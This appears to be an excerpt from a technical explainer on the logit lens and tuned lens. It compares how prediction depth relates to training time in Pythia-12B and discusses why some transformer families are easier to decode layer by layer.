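For individual examples, training time and depth are related. Belrose and colleagues used 143 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, which is far larger than a small model, to find the training step after which its answer to each multiple-choice question no longer changed. They then used the tuned lens on the finished model to find the prediction depth for the same question. The rank correlation between the two was positive in all 11 tasks they list, from 0.156 to 0.660. These are six of them:

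| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| QQP (do two questions match?) | 0.585 | −0.340 | F1 of 0.381 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

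The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens in eight of the 11 tasks. In QQP and QNLI, the two lenses gave correlations with opposite signs, so using only the logit lens would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Belrose and colleagues use both measures to estimate difficulty, but the answer a model settles on isn't necessarily correct. The model's accuracy is no better than chance on LogiQA, which has four options, and barely better than chance on QNLI, which has two, yet both correlations are above 0.4.

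A preference for one answer could produce such correlations. If the model already tends to answer "yes" early in training and in early layers, questions where it ends on "yes" will settle earlier, both in training and across layers, than questions where it ends on "no". Calculating the correlation separately for each final answer would remove this effect.

The size of the model's final preference could also explain why the two measures are correlated. If the model prefers one option by a wide margin, that option will probably still lead without the last few blocks or the last few thousand training steps. A narrow lead is easier to reverse in both cases. The measures could therefore be correlated even if the layers don't repeat the order in which the model learned.

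Memorized text may be an extreme case. After "It was the best of times", the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens gives the next words very high probability at early layers of Pythia-12B. A correlation across questions doesn't show that categories precede words within a single prediction.

### Why some families are easier to decode

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on GPT-Neo and OPT-125M. All three are decoder-only transformers whose small versions tie their embeddings, so tying alone is not enough to make early layers readable.

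The models seem to differ more in how their layers store information than in whether the layers contain it. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts in which the worked examples had wrong answers. When they decoded each layer with the tuned lens, the accuracy of BLOOM-560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B peaked at an early layer and fell to the random baseline by the last one. Earlier work had found the same pattern with the logit lens in models that the logit lens can decode. The early states of GPT-Neo evidently contain usable answers that the logit lens does not reveal.

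**Weight tying** makes the earliest readouts favour the current token, but it could also make early layers easier to decode by leading the model to keep its early states in the coordinates used for output. We can't tell from the matched GPT-2 and Pythia pairs which effect is stronger, because the models also differ in training data and architecture.

One way normalization matters is through the learned shift b in the final normalization. Removing b from GPT-2 small's readout made the early ranks much worse. That test changed only one factor, but it changed the readout and not the training.

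The position of the normalization matters too. Unlike GPT-2, OPT-350M normalizes the stream itself after each addition:

h_{ℓ+1} = LN(h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ))

Every later normalization then rescales all the earlier contributions, so removing the updates no longer leaves h_ℓ unchanged. Belrose and colleagues excluded OPT-350M from their comparison for this reason. Running the logit lens on both the original GPT-2 models and the versions without normalization layers would show how much normalization affects early readouts.

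Weight decay was part of nostalgebraist's explanation for why GPT-2's layers are readable, but GPT-Neo and OPT-125M differ from GPT-2 in too many ways for a comparison with them to test it.

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. This may lead a model to store information in several places, but that doesn't clearly make the information easier to decode with the output matrix. Skipping whole blocks at random during training should have a more direct effect, because the model would have to make predictions without some blocks' updates, and the logit lens relies on its ability to do this.

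| Factor | Did these comparisons change it alone? |
|---|---|
| Learned shift b | Yes, in the readout of GPT-2 small |
| Pretrained or random blocks | Yes, in the semantic-role models |
| Number of layers at fixed width | Yes, in TinyStories models, but this also changes the number of parameters |
| Weight tying | No |
| Position of the normalization | No |
| Weight decay | No |
| Dropout | No |

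TinyStories models take little compute to train, so researchers could use them to fill the gaps in this table. They could train pairs of models that differ only in weight tying, weight decay or dropout, with several random seeds for each, and compare logit lens and tuned lens results at every layer. If only the logit lens results changed, the factor would affect the coordinates of the early states. If both changed, it would probably affect how much information about the next token those states contain.
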